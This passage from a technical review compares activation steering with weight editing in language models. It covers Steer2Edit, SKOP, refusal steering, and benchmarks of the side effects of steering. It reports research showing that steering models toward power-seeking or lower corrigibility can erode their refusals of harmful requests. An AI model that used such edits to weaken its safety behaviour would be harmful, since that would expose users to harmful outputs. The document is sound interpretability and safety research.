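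However, an appendix describes several baselines as competitive here, including training the whole model, all MLPs, or random components. The evidence therefore supports avoiding causal tracing more strongly than it supports needing to find the lookup stage. Also, only one task was informative. Facts about athletes from a single sport all came back because the model could guess the rule, and the CounterFact facts didn't come back whichever components were selected.

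Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by tracing, a probe could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. It succeeded least often after lookup edits. Part of this difference comes from where the edits are, because changing a late layer can't alter activations in earlier layers. A probe on those earlier layers would give the same result however well the late edit worked.

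#### What this answers

Guo and colleagues show that edits that work equally well on the original prompt can differ greatly on other formats, a difference the rewrite score doesn't measure. Hase and colleagues tested paraphrases, but not multiple choice or relearning. A developer who wants to remove a fact in every format has good reason to try the early MLPs first.

But the two studies address different questions. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact reveals the best layer to edit for that fact. Guo and colleagues used one block of layers per model for all the athlete facts, which is closer to choosing a good layer for all facts than to locating each one. Those layers also overlap with the early and middle layers that ROME and MEMIT already edit.

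Their explanation for why the tracing methods failed fits attribution patching well, but not causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% in the extraction MLPs and 36% in the lookup MLPs, so it didn't favour extraction MLPs.

### Projection as a weight edit

Behaviours such as refusal have no subject token to serve as a key, so edits to them usually start from a direction. Removing a direction $d$ of length one from what a matrix writes is the same as editing the matrix:

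$$(I - dd^\top)(Wx) = \big((I - dd^\top)W\big)\,x$$

The edited matrix in the first section is $W(I - dd^\top)$ because activations there are rows instead of columns. Keeping $d$ out of the residual stream entirely requires making this change to the embedding and to every matrix that writes to the stream, and removing $d$ from any constant (bias) that a layer adds.

Changing $W$ cannot reproduce the effect of a steering vector. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the output by the same amount on every input, but the effect of a change to $W$ is zero when $x$ is zero and doubles when $x$ doubles. Adding $\alpha v$ to a bias would reproduce the steering exactly, including its effect on inputs unrelated to the behaviour.

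### Steer2Edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide how to change the weights of individual heads and neurons. They compute a difference in means $v$ for the output of each attention block and each MLP block. Every component in the block then gets an update of rank one:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}$$

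The vector $\hat v$ ensures that the component's output changes only along the steering direction. The vector $\hat k$ makes the change large on inputs for which the component already writes a lot along that direction. Substituting $\hat k$ into the update gives

$$W + \Delta W = (I + c\,\hat v\hat v^\top)\,W, \qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}$$

The edit therefore multiplies what the component writes along $\hat v$ by $1 + c$, and projection is the special case $c = -1$. Suppose a head writes 2 along the refusal direction on a harmful request and 0.1 on a maths problem. With $c = 1$, it writes 4 and 0.2. A steering vector that added 2 in both cases would give 4 and 2.1, which disturbs the maths much more. Like Stoehr and colleagues' activation scaling, the edit has nothing to amplify if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) stops the head from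 writing anything along $\hat v$.

The strength $\lambda$ depends on a score $g$, the cosine between $v$ and the component's average output:

$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, any component with a cosine between −0.16 and 0.16 is unchanged. A component with a cosine of 0.3 gets $\lambda = 3.5$, and one with −0.2 gets $\lambda = -1$, which reduces or reverses its output along $\hat v$.

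The score is a doubtful measure of responsibility. A head that writes the same amount along the refusal direction on every prompt contributes nothing to the difference between refusing and complying, but its average output can still have a high cosine with $v$. Computing the score also involves no patching or ablation, so it can't show that the behaviour depends on the component.

#### Trade-offs against activation steering

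Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three ways of steering activations: adding a vector to every block, adding a vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the model, and computing an adaptive push at that same layer. They measured how far each method moved the target behaviour and how much utility the model kept, meaning how well it still did on maths, programming and general-knowledge questions.

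At equal utility, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% on refusing jailbreak prompts, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. Steering one layer came close only for refusals in Mistral-7B. The edits still lowered utility. In Llama-2-7B, utility fell from 35.5% to 28.0% as refusals rose from 49.9% to 88.2%. In Llama-3-8B, it fell from 65.8% to 62.7% as the truthfulness score rose from 40.3% to 53.1%.

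Steer2Edit's lead may come partly from its search for good settings. The researchers varied three settings, starting with a grid of 125 combinations and then refining the search for each model and task. For the steering methods, they varied the strength of the push. They chose all settings on separate validation data, which prevents overfitting to the test. Even so, a method with more settings has more chances to find a good compromise.

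They also changed one part of the method at a time. Each table cell gives the target score followed by utility. In the second row, the edit responds to the component's average input instead of $\hat k$. In the third, the edit applies to every component instead of a selection.

| Version | Llama-2, refusal | Llama-3, truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2%, 28.0% | 53.1%, 62.7% | 57.0%, 44.4% |
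| Average input | 87.9%, 21.8% | 50.4%, 25.3% | 55.8%, 44.7% |
| Every component | 0.05%, 6.3% | 58.0%, 0.0% | 58.0%, 45.1% |

In the two Llama models, responding to the right inputs preserved utility while keeping the target score about the same, which supports the idea behind $\hat k$. In Gemma, it made no clear difference. Editing every component in Gemma did slightly better than the full method on both measures, so a sparse edit isn't always necessary.

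The third row also casts doubt on the truthfulness test. Editing every component left Llama-3 unable to answer any utility question, yet raised its truthfulness score from 40.3% to 53.1%. The test measures how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing would score 50%. The higher score may mean that the model has lost its preference for common misconceptions without becoming much better at recognising the truth.

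#### Heads for refusal, neurons for reasoning length

The best edits for refusal and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while the best edits for reasoning length changed many MLP neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues read this as evidence of where the model produces each behaviour. Part of the pattern comes from the settings. The search for refusal ended with $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 0.9, which forces sparse edits, while the search for reasoning length ended with $\alpha$ at 0.2 or less. In a better test, Sun and colleagues edited only heads or only MLP neurons, and again heads worked better for refusal and neurons for reasoning length. This is good evidence about where these edits work, though not about which components the unedited model uses.

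Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, to refusal. Their version changes one MLP a third of the way through the model and leaves out directions that harmless prompts use. It raised Llama-2's refusal rate only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They attribute the small gain to both the restriction to one layer and the excluded directions, but the experiment can't separate the two. Refusal may also be a poor fit for this kind of edit. A fact about the Space Needle has a key that recurs at the same token whenever someone mentions the building, but jailbreak prompts vary too much to share such a key.

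## How edits cause side effects and how these are measured

Side effects are changes in behaviour that an edit was not meant to cause. Steer2Edit's refusal edit made Llama-2 worse at unrelated tasks such as maths, Agarwal and colleagues' edit reversed correct minus signs, and V-Steer made more responses collapse when it edited every head. Attention heads illustrate how side effects arise, because a vector added to the residual stream can change both where a head attends and what it copies.

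### An added vector inside an attention head

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, after the usual rescaling. The head computes a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ there and a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ at every position $j$ up to $i$. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j$, leaving out a constant divisor. Adding a vector $v$ at every position changes the score to

$$(q_i + vW_Q)\cdot(k_j + vW_K) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot vW_K + vW_Q \cdot k_j + vW_Q \cdot vW_K$$

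Adding the same number to every position's score leaves the softmax attention weights unchanged. The second and fourth terms don't depend on the position $j$, so they have no effect on the weights. Only the third term, $vW_Q \cdot k_j$, can move attention from one token to another. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik derive this result in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026).

With the new attention weights $a'_{ij}$, the head writes

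$$\sum_j a'_{ij}\,(x_j + v)\,W_{OV} = \sum_j a'_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV} + vW_{OV}$$

The attention weights add up to one, so the last term is $vW_{OV}$ wherever the head attends. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) calls it the head's steering value vector.

Suppose a maths problem contains a price with a score of 2 and a filler word with a score of 0. The head copies $(1, 0)$ from the price and $(0, 1)$ from the filler word. The added vector lowers the price's score by 1, raises the filler word's score by 1, and has a steering value vector of $(0, 2)$.

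| What changes | Attention to the price | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | (0.88, 0.12) |
| Attention only | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Values only | 0.88 | (0.88, 2.12) |
| Both | 0.50 | (0.50, 2.50) |

If steering was meant to raise the second number, the steering value vector produces most of the intended effect. The shift in attention adds little to that effect, but it makes the model lose much of its information about the price.

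In real models the second and fourth terms don't cancel perfectly. If one adds $v$ only to generated tokens, the second term changes how much attention those tokens get relative to the prompt. The rescaling factor also differs between tokens, so different keys receive different multiples of $vW_K$. Finally, the models in both studies rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so both terms vary with the distance between two tokens. Luo and colleagues' experiments add a vector only to the queries, so neither term arises.

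### Refusal steering with attention frozen

Cheng and colleagues tested how much each of these routes matters when a vector changes a model's behaviour. They studied refusal because a single vector can strongly increase or decrease it. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and their main vector was a difference in means, added to every token at one layer.

To freeze attention, they ran the model without steering at each step and saved its attention weights. They then ran it with steering on the same text, using the saved weights in every layer. Further tests removed other parts of the vector's effect. The table shows how much of the change in behaviour disappeared, across three models and two sets of prompts.

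| Part of the effect removed | Average loss (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.83 | 3–15 |
| All changes in values | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| Steering value vectors only | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17 | 23–76 |

Cheng and colleagues describe the first result as an 8.83% drop in performance, but their figures are differences in percentage points. Steering had changed the rates by 79 to 99 points, so freezing attention removed about 10% of the effect on average, which is still small compared with the other rows. The losses aren't separate shares of the effect, since the same change may require both the values and the MLPs.

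Freezing attention also doesn't remove every influence of steering on it, because the unsteered run that supplied the weights processed what the steered model had already written. Once the steered response began with an apology, for example, the saved weights reflected that apology. The experiment therefore shows only that the vector doesn't need to change attention directly at each step.

A circuit analysis gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues used attribution patching with integrated gradients to compare steered and unsteered activations on the same text, at every token where the two runs would have produced different words. Between 8% and 11% of the connections from the steered layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Almost none of the strongest connections led into queries or keys.

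They also trained two more vectors for Gemma and Llama with other methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, yet a circuit found with one vector carried most of the effect of another. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. This helps explain how different steering vectors can have similar effects on behaviour, since they may act through the same later components.

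The steering value vectors were sometimes easier to interpret than the steering vector. Under the logit lens, one of Gemma's trained vectors gave unrelated words, but after one attention head transformed it, the words were close in meaning to "forbidden". The same head did this with the other two vectors. The words shown are a selection from the top 20, so they are better as illustrations than as a measure of how interpretable the vectors are.

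#### Most entries were unnecessary

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether steering needed every entry in a vector. They estimated how strongly the output responded to each entry and set those with low estimates to zero. Most of the steering effect remained after they removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In Gemma, removing the smallest entries instead worked nearly as well, up to about 80%, which means that much of the reduction didn't require estimating each entry's effect.

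A vector with few non-zero entries can still have many side effects. Every later component reads the whole residual stream, so even a $v$ with one non-zero entry can change attention in hundreds of heads through $vW_Q$. Sparsity reduces side effects only if the removed entries caused them, but Cheng and colleagues chose which entries to keep based on their effect on refusal.

### Attention that moves to the wrong tokens

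Luo and colleagues studied a form of steering that works entirely through attention. They add a vector $r$ to the queries in every head of every layer, leaving the keys and values in that head unchanged. The score of token $j$ relative to another token $m$ then changes by

$$r \cdot (k_j - k_m)$$

again leaving out a constant. Steering has an effect only if this difference is not zero for some pair of tokens.

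On ordinary prompts, most attention heads concentrate on a small share of the tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention on average. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward power-seeking on such prompts, the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the head's total attention in 31% of the cases measured, where each case is one head at one step.

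One of their maths examples shows an effect of this loss. The problem gives the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asks for the total with a tip, but the steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 problems, steering lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, and 11% of responses wrongly claimed that information was missing. Even if the model would have solved all 11 of those problems without steering, they would explain only half of the drop in accuracy.

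#### Removing part of the vector

Removing every part of $r$ that changes relative scores would remove the benefit along with the side effects, because query steering has no other way to act on the head. Luo and colleagues found that removing the directions behind only 20% of the variation in keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes less:

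1. Run the model on 4,000 ordinary prompts, and for each head separate the focus tokens from the rest.
2. Subtract the keys of other tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the directions that account for 90% of the squared length of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from $r$ in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb the differences most. Use the original vector in all other heads.

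Suppose the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens only along $(1, 0)$, and the steering vector is $(1, 2)$. SKOP changes the vector to $(0, 2)$, which no longer moves attention away from the focus tokens. The new vector can still move attention from one focus token to another if their keys differ in the second coordinate. Luo and colleagues suspect this is why steering keeps most of its benefit, but they haven't tested it separately.

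In Llama, ordinary query steering for truthfulness raised the truthfulness score from 46.1 to 66.1 but lowered the average score on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and maths from 59.6 to 26.6. With SKOP, the truthfulness score was 65.9 and the average on the other four tests was 55.5.

The results for Gemma-9B are less clear. In the main comparison, ordinary query steering scored 1.93 for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4, and SKOP scored 2.25. But in a sensitivity test on the same model and trait, the vector without projection scored 2.61. The unsteered score was 1.62, so by that comparison SKOP lost more than a third of the gain. The two tests may have used different steering strengths. In the sensitivity test, projection still raised the average on the other four tests from 12.6 to 50.0.

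If steering does harm by pulling attention away from a few important tokens, the harm should be greater in longer texts, which contain more distractors. Luo and colleagues tested this by steering Llama to put its responses in quotation marks while it retrieved a value hidden in a long text. At 1,000 tokens, ordinary query steering barely affected retrieval. At 16,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 72.6%, while accuracy with SKOP was 88.2%. These results fit the explanation well, but they come from one model and a very simple steering goal.

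#### Comparing the two parts at equal length

Luo and colleagues also tested the kept and removed parts of the vector separately. They steered only the 20% of heads most at risk, using the truthfulness vector in Llama at one fixed strength. Utility is the average score on common-sense and maths questions. The last column shows how often the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of a head's attention.

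| Vector added to the heads most at risk | Truthfulness | Utility | Attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Kept part | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Removed part | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The removed part added only 1.7 points of truthfulness but lowered utility by 18.4 points, which is 63% of the whole vector's 29.1-point loss. The kept part added 7.4 points of truthfulness and lowered utility by 6.0 points.

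The removed part seemed nearly useless for truthfulness partly because it was short. At the same length as the kept part (last row), it raised truthfulness by 6.2 points, almost as much as the kept part did, but lowered utility by 44.7 points. Both parts can therefore steer the model, but the removed part lowers utility by about seven points for each point of truthfulness gained, compared with less than one for the kept part.

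Utility fell most where attention losses were most common, which supports Luo and colleagues' account, but the four edits may differ in other ways that affect utility. A more direct test would be to restore the original attention weights on the focus tokens and measure how much utility returned.

SKOP shortens the vector slightly, so weaker steering could explain its advantage. To check this, Luo and colleagues steered all heads, shortening the vectors in the riskiest ones by the same amount as SKOP but leaving their direction unchanged. Truthfulness was almost the same as with SKOP (64.5 versus 64.1), but utility was much lower (36.4 versus 62.6). SKOP's advantage therefore depends much more on the direction of what it removes than on the reduction in length.

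### Does the benefit travel through values and the harm through keys?

In one study, refusal steering worked mainly through values and MLPs, while in the other, query steering did damage by changing how queries matched keys. If both results held for the same edit, adding a vector to the residual stream while freezing the attention weights could keep most of the benefit without the harm.

Neither study tested this. Luo and colleagues changed only the queries, so both the benefit and the harm had to pass through attention scores. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the vector still changed refusal with attention frozen, but not whether freezing attention protected the model's performance on other tasks.

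The studies also differ in models, behaviours and the number of layers steered. Cheng and colleagues steered refusal at one layer in three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues steered truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at every layer of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Refusal may depend unusually little on attention because it often requires only a few stock opening words. Formatting a response or using a fact from the prompt could depend more on attention.

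One of Luo and colleagues' baselines, Inference-Time Intervention, suggests that an edit can cause harm without directly changing queries or keys. It adds its vector to a head's output, after that head has computed its attention. In Llama, it averaged 26.4 on the four utility tests, almost the same as ordinary query steering. But later heads read the altered stream, so the vector could still have redirected their attention. Running both edits with every layer's attention frozen, then testing the model on maths, would help show whether redirected attention causes the harm.

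### Weakened safety behaviour

An edit can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to the trait being steered. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci reported that steering for corrigibility, power-seeking or self-awareness could make models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that this happened in all three models they tested. A developer who checked only the intended trait and general abilities would have missed this effect.

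Li and Kasneci tried to remove the harmful part of each vector without losing the rest. They trained a direction to subtract from the vector to restore the model's normal refusals of harmful requests. One constraint kept the model's responses to prompts about the trait close to those the original vector produced. Another kept refusals of harmless requests from increasing.

The corrected vectors brought average safety close to or above the unsteered model's level. They also preserved an average of 88% to 113% of the trait change, depending on the model. Removing the usual refusal direction from the steering vectors helped much less, so the overlap with that direction explains only part of the problem.

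The separation was imperfect. When Li and Kasneci dropped the constraint on preserving the trait in one test, the resulting vector pushed the trait the opposite way. Without the constraint on harmless requests, the model refused 13 percentage points more of them. Removing the direction they found met all three requirements reasonably well, but this doesn't show that the model handles safety and the steered trait through separate mechanisms.

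SKOP and the correction by Li and Kasneci both keep the steering method and change only the vector. SKOP uses the structure of attention on ordinary prompts and requires no examples of a particular side effect. Li and Kasneci's method requires the developer to know which behaviour to protect and to have prompts that test it, so it is better suited to correcting a known safety problem than to finding an unexpected one.

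### When an aggregate score misleads

Even a test aimed at the right behaviour can mislead if it combines several results into one score. In a study of social bias presented at a 2025 ICML workshop, steering fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate score could improve without a matching reduction in bias.

Suppose a test gives a model three ways to continue a sentence: one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype and one unrelated. The score is the share of the model's choices that are related, multiplied by a measure of balance. Balance is 1 if the model chooses the two related kinds equally often and 0 if all its related choices are of one kind.

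| | Stereotyped | Contradicts the stereotype | Unrelated | Related share | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| After steering | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score rises by a quarter only because the model has stopped choosing the unrelated continuation. It still chooses the stereotype by three to one. Reporting the three shares separately would show this.

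### Eleven measures of side effects

Earlier evaluations of steering usually covered only a few side effects. A 2024 evaluation by Bhalla and colleagues, for example, found that interventions could make generated text less coherent, and AxBench checked fluency and whether responses addressed the instruction. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced SteerScope, a broader suite with 15 measures. One covers how clearly the response expresses the target concept, three cover generalisation and dependence on training data, and the other eleven cover side effects:

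| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Task abilities | Language understanding; general knowledge; maths; relevance to the instruction; compliance with instructions that a program can check |
| Safety and reliability | Resistance to jailbreaks; refusals of harmless requests; social bias when the context leaves the answer open; social bias when it settles the answer; truthfulness |

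Yang and colleagues set up every score so that higher is better, then subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's. A positive difference counts as damage. For social bias, they measure the size of the bias and ignore its direction, so the score would not change if steering replaced a bias against one group with an equally large bias in that group's favour.

The study tested 23 methods for bringing a given concept into a model's responses, including full fine-tuning, two kinds of prompting, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. It used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 and up to 500 concepts from AxBench. The more resource-intensive tests used 50 concepts, and full fine-tuning used only 20.

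Yang and colleagues varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted its effect on the target against its average side effects. Side effects generally increased with the effect on the target. Methods with trained interventions tended to do better than those with interventions computed directly from activations, such as the difference in means.

#### Comparison with a prompt

For the strongest baseline, Yang and colleagues had a language model write a short instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request. In both Gemma models, no activation steering method elicited the target concept more strongly than this prompt without also causing greater average side effects.

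Some activation methods had a stronger effect on the target. The best-known is A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. In the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 across the side-effect measures. A developer who needs the strongest possible effect might accept that loss, but these results give no evidence that an activation edit would do less damage than the prompt when both have the same effect on the target.

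The average can hide differences between methods, as in the bias example. Two methods may have the same average loss even if one slightly lowers every score and the other severely weakens resistance to jailbreaks. Developers who can't accept a particular kind of damage need to check the score for it separately.

Yang and colleagues also found that steering often kept its intended effect when prompts differed from those used to build the intervention, but side effects tended to get worse, mainly because responses became less fluent and less relevant. Testing only the intended effect could therefore make an edit appear to transfer well even though the responses have become less useful.

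### Choosing between an internal edit and a prompt

These results are consistent with AxBench's earlier comparison of steering and prompting. They make a prompt the sensible first choice when a developer can describe the desired behaviour and the model follows the description. A prompt is also easier to inspect and change, and requires no access to the model's activations.

Internal edits still have advantages over prompts. V-Steer, for example, made models follow the system prompt far more often than a more emphatic instruction did. A steering coefficient also allows continuous adjustment of a behaviour's strength, which a prompt does not. RePS showed that an internal edit can withstand adversarial prompts that override an instruction.

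SteerScope's concepts may also favour prompting, because each one comes with a description that a language model can turn into an instruction. The results may differ for behaviours that are hard to describe or that the model exhibits even when told not to. For example, a model told not to guess may still invent facts about an unfamiliar person because it does not detect that it is guessing.

Another limitation is that most of the activation methods were not matched to the mechanism behind each concept. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer intervention at layer 20, for all concepts and in both models. That is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. The comparison is therefore a better test of ready-made steering methods than of edits whose layer, components and strength are chosen by analysing the target behaviour.

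SteerScope also didn't include SKOP or Li and Kasneci's correction, and Luo and colleagues didn't compare SKOP with a prompt. SKOP greatly reduced the damage from ordinary query steering, but that doesn't show it would do less damage than a well-written instruction. Testing SKOP and such an instruction at the same level of truthfulness, with all eleven measures, would show whether editing activations is worth the extra work for that behaviour.
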